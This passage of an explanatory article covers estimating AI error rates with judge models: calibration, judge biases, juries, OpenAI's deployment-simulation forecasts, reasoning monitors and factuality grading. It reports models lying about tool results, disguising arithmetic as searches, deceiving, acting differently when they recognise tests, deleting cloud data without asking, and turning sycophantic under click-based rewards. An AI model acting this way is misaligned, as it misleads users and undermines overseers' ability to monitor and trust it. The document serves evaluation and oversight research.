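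Larger savings are still possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. That does not seem to be true of research proposals, given how poorly models did on TASTE.

The theorem also assumes that the company chooses answers for the officer uniformly at random. It could instead use the judge's verdicts to choose them, with the Neyman allocation described earlier. With 2,000 labels, she would check about 630 flagged answers and 1,370 passed ones. The standard error would fall to 0.28 points, the same as with about 4,900 uniformly chosen answers. The estimate stays unbiased even if the judge is poor. So the expense judge is more useful for choosing what the officer reads than for adjusting her results afterwards. The precision depends on finding about a dozen errors among the passed answers, so the company should not check many fewer of them.

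### Calibration on other traffic or another model

A company short of labels might want to reuse old ones. Suppose its calibration sample comes from appeals, where 20% of the assistant's answers were wrong, and the judge's two error rates are the same there as in ordinary traffic. The judge also flags 20% of the appeals, so its average error on them is zero. Plain prediction-powered inference then makes no correction and gives an estimate of 8%. The tuned version, with a weight fitted to the appeals, gives 11%, and inversion gives the correct 4%.

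Lee and colleagues prefer inversion for this reason, despite its higher variance. However, the advantage requires $t$ and $a$ to be the same in both sets of questions. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that they are the same if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. But appeals probably involve harder questions, which are also harder for the judge.

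The same assumption can fail when the company compares two assistants. Suppose a new version reduces the true error rate from 4% to 3% but explains its answers in an unfamiliar style, so that the judge flags 7% of its right answers instead of 5%. The judge then flags 9.2% of all its answers. If the company inverts that figure with the old error rates, it gets

$$\frac{0.092 - 0.05}{0.75} \approx 5.6\%,$$

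and concludes that the new version is worse.

Fiedler found a reversal of this kind with real models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from a harder version of the general-knowledge exam. In mathematics, the judges graded both models about equally well. In biology, the difference $t - a$ for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using one calibration sample for both models gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. Inversion divides by $t - a$, so when $t - a$ is 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate by about ten points.

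Comparing raw verdicts is no safer. If two assistants each have an error rate of 4%, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of one's right answers and 5.5% of the other's, their flag rates will differ by 12 standard errors after a million verdicts on each. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) shows that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, false findings like this were most likely where researchers would call the agreement between judge and humans "almost perfect". A likely reason is that an accurate judge adds little noise, which makes a small bias easier to mistake for a real difference.

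The expense company can avoid these problems with little extra work by reusing the officer's blind labels. As long as employees still ask similar questions, it can run the new version and the judge on the same 2,000 questions and estimate the judge's errors again.

### A change of judge

The judge can also change, sometimes because its developer updates the model. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong answers that the judge flags to 85% and lowers its false-alarm rate to 4%. It will now flag 7.2% of answers. If the company still uses the old error rates, inversion will give an estimated error rate of 3.0%, a quarter lower than before, even though the assistant has not improved.

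Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges of different sizes and release dates on the same answers. On LLMBar, where the worse answer in each pair is often superficially attractive, accuracy rose from 46% with the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 62% with the 4-billion version and 68% with the 32-billion version. But on another benchmark, PandaLM, the largest version scored 77% and the smallest 78%. Four successive releases of MiniMax M2 showed no reliable improvement from one to the next. No judge was best on all four datasets.

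A newer or larger judge may therefore be no better on the company's own questions. The company should record which version of the judge produced each verdict and have the judge grade the calibration sample again after every change to it. Regrading requires only computing, because the officer's labels do not depend on the judge.

### Too few human labels

With few labels, the corrections become unreliable. Arawjo built a statistical tool that reports no results with fewer than 15 human labels, but that minimum is much too low when errors are rare. At an error rate of 4%, 15 randomly chosen answers will include no wrong ones 54% of the time, and the company then can't estimate $t$, the share of wrong answers that the judge catches. Even with 100 labels, it should expect only four wrong answers. If the judge catches three of them, $t$ could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

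Arawjo suggests, based on simulations, that $\rho^2$ should be at least 0.4 for a judge to be worth using, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The expense judge, at 0.29, falls in between. The gain of 800 effective labels may be worth having if the judge is cheap to run, but uncertainty about the best weight could cancel much of that gain if the calibration sample is small.

One response is to rule out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the assistant's error rate and the judge's two error rates together, but restricts the judge's rates to ranges that the human labels support. These ranges narrow as labels accumulate. The restriction reduces noise, but it biases the estimate if the true rates lie outside the ranges. The average squared error fell by up to about 9%. A version that also separated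 answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains where labels were scarcest. A 30% reduction is useful, but collecting 40% more labels would have about the same effect.

### Why verdicts alone cannot reveal the bias

Without any human labels, the company knows only that the judge flags 8% of answers, which gives one equation, $0.08 = a + (t-a)L$, with three unknowns. The true error rate could be 4% with the judge described above, 8% with a perfect judge, 10% with a judge that misses a fifth of errors and never raises a false alarm, or zero with a judge that flags 8% of right answers. All of these produce the same 8% flag rate, so having the judge grade more answers can't distinguish between them.

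The same problem occurs when a judge compares answers in pairs, but a popular statistical remedy can hide it. Judges tend to prefer elaborate answers, so an analyst might fit a model that includes the preference as a term. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the qualities of two answers, let $x$ be 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and let $c$ be the strength of the bias. The log-odds that the judge prefers A are

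$$q_A - q_B + c\,(x_A - x_B).$$

Suppose answer A is elaborate, answer B is terse, and the judge prefers A 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. Perhaps A is better by 1 and the judge is unbiased. The answers could also be equally good, with a bias of 1 toward elaborate answers, or A could be worse by 1, with a bias of 2. In general, adding any number to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting it from the bias $c$ leaves the predictions unchanged.

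Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. The data fitted every value of $c$ equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Software that reports a single "debiased" score relies on a prior assumption to get it, usually that quality is unrelated to elaboration. The correction helps when that is roughly true, but it penalises real quality when better answers also tend to be more elaborate. In the paper's simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

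To check whether the correction brings the judge closer to human judgment, Xu and colleagues propose testing it on a few trusted labels and applying it only if agreement improves. With at least ten trusted labels, their test allowed no harmful corrections in 6,000 decisions, though they say the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 6%.

The other solution is to show the judge the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. The quality terms then cancel, and the log-odds of the judge preferring the elaborate version equal $c$, so a 73% preference for it means a bias of 1. This requires no human labels, but it assumes that elaboration adds nothing of value. If employees understand the longer explanation better, some of the measured bias is a legitimate preference.

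### Position, length and self-preference

The order of the answers also affects judges' verdicts. Yang and colleagues swapped the two answers in each LLMBar pair, which should never change the winner. The smallest Qwen3 judge changed its verdict in 32% of cases and the MiniMax judges in 12% to 15%. A company can cancel much of this bias by presenting each pair in both orders. The researchers also padded answers with innocuous text to measure length bias, which was 0.55 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

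Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini always preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers, but that obvious filler counted against an answer. Across the 15 judges they tested, the preference for elaboration was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. Correcting the bias in five cheap but competent judges raised the share of the five best answers that they identified by 20 to 32 percentage points. A company that grades a million answers a month has good reason to choose a cheap judge, so it should test for this bias.

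Judge models may also favour their own outputs. Dorner and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which models rated their own outputs above those of other models.

Self-preference can make a judge's verdicts less useful even as its raw error estimate looks more accurate. Suppose the company uses the same model as both assistant and judge, and the judge flags only 40% of the assistant's wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. The estimated error rate will be 3.5%, close to the true 4%, because the missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel out. But $\rho^2$ is only 0.16, below Arawjo's minimum, and adding the judge's verdicts to 2,000 human labels would improve precision only as much as about 400 more labels would. If the company then compared this assistant with one built on a different model, the judge would probably miss more of its own model's mistakes, so each assistant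 would need a separate calibration.

### Juries of similar judges

If one judge is unreliable, the company could use three and take the majority verdict. Suppose each judge flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and their mistakes are independent. The majority would flag 89.6% of wrong answers and 0.7% of right ones. The error rate measured this way would be 4.3%, and the tuned correction would make an estimate from 2,000 human labels about as precise as one from 7,700 human labels without a judge.

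Real judges tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly errors were correlated when they asked one model for several verdicts on the same pair of answers. On LLMBar the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. If each judge makes a certain mistake at rate $e$ and the correlation is $r$, then once one judge has made it, the chance that another does too is

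$$r + (1-r)\,e.$$

With $e$ at 5% and $r$ at 0.7, that is 71.5%, compared with 5% for independent judges. In the researchers' model of correlated votes, a jury of three such judges would flag 80.5% of wrong answers and 4.8% of right ones. Its measured error rate would be 7.8%, compared with 8% for a single judge. The 2,000 human labels would be worth about 2,900 instead of 2,800, and judging would cost three times as much.

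The measured gains were similarly small. On LLMBar, one verdict from the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time, the majority vote of three verdicts 47.5%, and the majority vote of five 48.2%. Predictions that allowed for the correlation were within two percentage points of the observed accuracy for every jury drawn from a single model, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine points.

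Juries of models from different developers also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, which fits the overlap between the two models' errors on the financial exams. Before paying for more judges, the company can use its calibration sample to count how often a second judge is right when the first is wrong.

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts. Pairing a weak judge with a strong one raised accuracy by 24 to 32 percentage points over the opening round. But the software replaced unreadable verdicts with a default answer and kept no record of when it did so, so some of the improvement may not come from debate. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and GLM-5.1, a much stronger judge, together reached 89.7%, slightly below the 90.0% that GLM-5.1 scored on its own.

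## Measuring failures in live chatbot traffic

A general-purpose chatbot can fail in many more ways than an expense assistant, and no single officer could recognise them all. The developer therefore relies mostly on judge models. Any failure rate the developer publishes depends on which conversations it counted and what it used in place of the missing label. OpenAI has described both choices in some detail for ChatGPT.

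### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published a way to estimate a model's failure rates before release, called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
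2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search through these replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze a grading prompt for each kind, and count how often the grader flags the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on live conversations with the new model, and compare.

Let $r_c(X \to Y)$ be the rate of failure $c$ when model $X$ answers openings from model $Y$'s conversations, and let $r_c(X)$ be the rate when $X$ is in use. The researchers forecast $r_c(5.4)$, the rate for GPT-5.4, by measuring $r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)$, the rate when GPT-5.4 answers openings from conversations with GPT-5.2.

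The simulation covers one reply at a time. Earlier replies in the conversation still come from the old model, and the user can't react to the new reply. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded enterprise accounts, traffic from outside developers' apps and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of failure, such as harassment, encouraging emotional dependence and lying about what a tool returned.

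The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. For the earlier models, the team ran the simulations in hindsight.

### How close the forecasts came

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care most about which failures will become more common. OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, both methods gave a forecast and the failure rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

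The forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and failure. Some failures are over a hundred times as common as others, so any method that roughly separates common failures from rare ones will get a high correlation, which makes the 0.91 less impressive. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

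The registered test against those old rates gave no evidence that the simulation was better overall ($p$ = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. These included eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and three of the nine where it changed less. This makes sense, since the old rate is still close when little has changed. But a developer can't be sure before release which categories will change, so they can't rely on the simulation only where it works best.

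The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its prediction was worst for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser but presents this as a search. The actual rate was 21 times the predicted one, so GPT-5.2's old rate would have been a better guess.

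OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. According to the summary, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

The automated search for unlisted failures has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the search found it when the researchers later simulated that model's release. In GPT-5.4's live traffic, the search found nothing new. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about three replies per 100,000, assuming the search never misses a failure that appears at least ten times in its sample. Finding calculator hacking, a single and fairly common failure, is weak evidence for that assumption.

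### Splitting the forecast error in two

A forecast can be wrong because users start different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own live conversations. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4)} = \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4)}.$$

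The left-hand factor compares old and new openings, using the same model and the same simulation. The right-hand factor compares simulated and real replies to GPT-5.4's own traffic, and would be 1 in a perfect simulation. The two errors can offset each other, for example if old openings double the estimate and the simulation halves it.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without simulation error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation must account for at least an eightfold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed that difference.

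This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. However, the comparison involved successive models in similar products, and a major new feature could change the conversations much more. Failure rates also drift, and in the median category they varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of that. The researchers suggest drawing openings from the most recent traffic.

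Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. When a model compared real and simulated transcripts side by side, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the additional information, the figure was 11.6%.

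### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues also tested the method on WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by people who got free access to ChatGPT models in return. Forecasts based on the openings of 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have a given failure less often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

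The public data worked worst for failures that involve tools or long tasks. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors in the six categories most connected to such work were about 37 times as large as those in the others. WildChat is mostly short chats from before such uses were common.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking review each model's replies to 10,000 prompts and flag any behaviour as misaligned, without giving it a list of failures. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those models had a correlation of 0.97. The researchers warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 could share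 that bias. The agreement with Petri is more reassuring because a competitor built it, although both methods may mostly measure a model's general quality.

### Agreement between two verdicts of the same grader

The forecast and the outcome come from the same grader, so their agreement shows that the simulation can predict the grader's verdicts, but not that those verdicts are right.

Suppose a failure occurs in 100 replies per 100,000, and the grader catches a fifth of them and raises no false alarms. The forecast and the measured outcome would both be 20 per 100,000, so the forecast would look perfect even though the true rate was five times as high.

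False alarms could have an even larger effect on rare failures. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce a measured rate of 10 per 100,000 for a failure that never happens. GPT-5.4's measured rate for non-violent wrongdoing was 11.4 per 100,000, and several other categories had similar or lower rates. If each category had its own steady false-alarm rate, those rates would be included in both the forecast and the outcome and would raise the correlation between them.

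Here the reference label is the verdict of a frozen grader, one of the proxy definitions. The check after release still tests the forecast against that label, and the forecast for calculator hacking failed the check. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the grading may be imperfect. They used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier reports, but a grader can make different mistakes on different traffic.

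Estimates of how often a model deceives can depend heavily on the monitor's false-alarm rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that checked models' written reasoning in a representative set of conversations. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of replies from o3 and 2.1% from its successor, gpt-5-thinking. On a separate internal dataset, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of deceptive replies. If it caught the same share in live traffic and raised no false alarms there, the true rates would be 5.7% and 2.5%, a 2.3-fold reduction. If it also flagged 1% of honest replies, the true rates would be 4.6% and 1.3%, a 3.5-fold reduction.

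Human reviewers could settle much of this by labelling a random sample of simulated and live replies without knowing which were which or how the grader had classified them. Checking the flagged replies would take fairly little work. At a rate of 35.2 flags per 100,000 conversations, the roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 would contain about 250 flagged as calculator hacking, and reading them all would show how many were real.

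Finding the failures that the grader misses would take far more work. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10 per 100,000 replies, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 unflagged replies and find no failures. They could reduce the work by sampling risky-looking replies at a higher rate and weighting the results, as in the expense audits.

With labels for both groups, the corrections for judge errors would turn the grader's rate into an estimate of how often reviewers would find a failure. The developer could also check whether the grader makes the same mistakes on the old model as on the new one. If it doesn't, some of the 12 correct calls about direction might reflect changes in the grader's errors. The estimate would still depend on what reviewers can recognise. For some categories, they would also need to see the model's reasoning. For example, a claim counts as a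 fabricated fact only if the model indicated in its reasoning that the claim was untrue.

### Models that recognise tests

A labelled sample can stand for the rest of the traffic only if the model treats both alike. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will appear safer than it is. Replayed conversations should help, since they look like ordinary use, and Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Monitors then searched the original model's reasoning for thoughts about oversight, and for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test:

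| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight | Stated awareness of an alignment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.076% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.0% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench coding problems | 100% | 29.1% | 0% |

The classifier seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Its false alarms on live traffic were mostly conversations in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, but the monitors judged that thoughts about oversight affected decisions much more often in the alignment tests than in the simulation.

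The similar rates for live and simulated traffic are good evidence that the simulation lacks the usual clues. They do not prove that a model could never tell the two apart, because the classifier only assessed whether each transcript, taken alone, looked like a test. The side-by-side comparison used for agents checks this more directly.

Newer models have made the problem harder. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. In the side-by-side comparison, the judge mistook Astra's simulated transcript for the real one 42.6% of the time, which OpenAI considers the more informative figure.

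Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and Sol received 73. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but test awareness might. Astra showed awareness in about 5,200 tasks (9.6%). If those were ordinary tasks on which it would otherwise have misbehaved at its usual rate, excluding them would raise its rate only from 0.063% to about 0.069%. But if Astra recognises a test mainly when it has a chance to do something serious, even a small share of hidden failures among those tasks could outnumber the 34 flags.

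OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check only covers awareness that models write down. In "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for monitoring. The trend seems to be continuing at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November system card reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

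Random audits of live replies avoid this problem, but they can't provide an estimate before release.

### Grading factual claims

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI also used a judge model with web access to look for false claims in replies to prompts representative of real ChatGPT use. OpenAI reported that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's. The share of replies with at least one major error was 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% for o3. Replies from gpt-5-thinking still contained 7.2 correct claims on average, compared with 7.7 for o3, so the improvement did not come from saying much less.

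People who independently checked claims extracted by the grader agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. This may be a good reason to trust the grader over hurried human checkers, but it leaves no independent standard for checking the grader's labels. If the checked claims were typical, disagreements would be more than five times as common as the errors reported for gpt-5-thinking, so its 4.5% error rate is uncertain. The comparison with o3 is more reliable, provided that the grader makes similar mistakes on both models.

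The error rates in GPT-5.2's system card may not be comparable with those in GPT-5's, because OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the model's settings between the two tests. According to Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 card reported errors in 0.8% of that model's claims and a major error in 5.8% of its replies. For GPT-5 Thinking, it reported 1.1% and 7.3%. Compared with the figures in GPT-5's own card, GPT-5 Thinking's error rate for claims was about a quarter as high, and its rate for replies was about one and a half times as high.

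By September 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported factuality on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The grader records whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26 for GPT-6.1 Terra, includes the same kind of test.

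OpenAI warns that these results are not error rates for ordinary use. Nobody knows the chance that a user flags a given error, so the weighting used for random audits can't correct the sample. The sample also contains only errors that somebody noticed.

The comparison between models can also mislead, because a new model can look much better on old models' flagged errors without being more accurate overall. Suppose two assistants each get 4% of questions wrong, and their errors are independent. On a test made entirely of the first assistant's errors, the first would get every question wrong if it repeated its answers, and the second would get 4% wrong.

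Other developers publish factuality and honesty scores, but many come from specially written tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores of 80.0% for rejecting false premises and 95.4% on MASK, which tests whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes to be false. The designers of such tests know what a good answer looks like, so the labels are clearer than in live traffic, but the scores do not measure how often ordinary users receive a false answer.

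### User reactions as a search signal and as a reward

Users also react to bad answers without reporting them. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then work out whether the model had caused it. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT didn't check what the user meant before writing a macro that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained.

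Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Mood is therefore useful for choosing which conversations to inspect, but most violations could still be in the others. For example, if mood worsened in 10% of conversations and violations were twice as common in those as in the rest, they would contain only 18% of all violations.

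Sheahan uses mood only to find cases, not as something to optimise. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why that distinction matters. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training reward, and the updated model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It included other changes, so the clicks may not have been the only cause.

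Suppose employees click thumbs-up on 90% of the expense assistant's approvals and 20% of its refusals, whether or not the answer is right. An assistant trained to maximise thumbs-up clicks would approve every claim. If the policy excludes 30% of claims, the assistant would be wrong on those claims by the officer's standard while earning the best possible click score.

If the company used the same clicks only to choose what the officer reads, she would see many correct refusals and miss most of the wrong approvals. That would waste her time, but correct refusals would not be counted as errors, because she would still label each answer she read. If the company fixed only the failures it found this way, a milder form of the problem could develop, because the remaining errors would increasingly be ones that employees liked.

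OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

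That is a large improvement, and a sycophancy score is probably a better target than clicks, but it is still a proxy. If the same scorer also measured the live replies, some of the fall could be flattery that it no longer detects. People could estimate how much by labelling a random sample of those replies.
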